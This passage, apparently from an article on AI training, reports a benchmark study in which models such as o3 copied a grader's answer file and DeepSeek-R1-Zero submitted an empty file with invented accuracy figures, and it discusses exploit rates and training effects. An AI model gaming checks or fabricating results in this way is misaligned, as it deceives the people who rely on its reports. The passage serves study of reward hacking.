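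Thaman measured how much such patches can achieve, using a benchmark that gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek long tasks with both an honest solution and a shortcut. One task required finding certain records in a large log file. In one run, o3 found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them. When Thaman removed access to that file, the same agent solved the task honestly. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, saw that the program never opened the trained model it required, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

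Simple protections of this kind cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. This is strong evidence that developers can block many exploits with little effort. However, Thaman tested finished models without training them on the protected tasks, so the result shows that the models had fewer opportunities to cheat, not that they became less inclined to.

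Training seems to affect that inclination. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained mainly with reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but then learned mostly from example answers, exploited 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

Better checkers worked in these cases because someone could recognize the exploit and knew what a correct solution looked like. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data behind the GPT-4o update contained no such exploit to patch, because users sincerely approved of the responses. Even on coding tasks, models that almost never exploited Thaman's standard versions did so more often on harder ones, which suggests that their training suppresses cheating mainly when they can find an honest solution.
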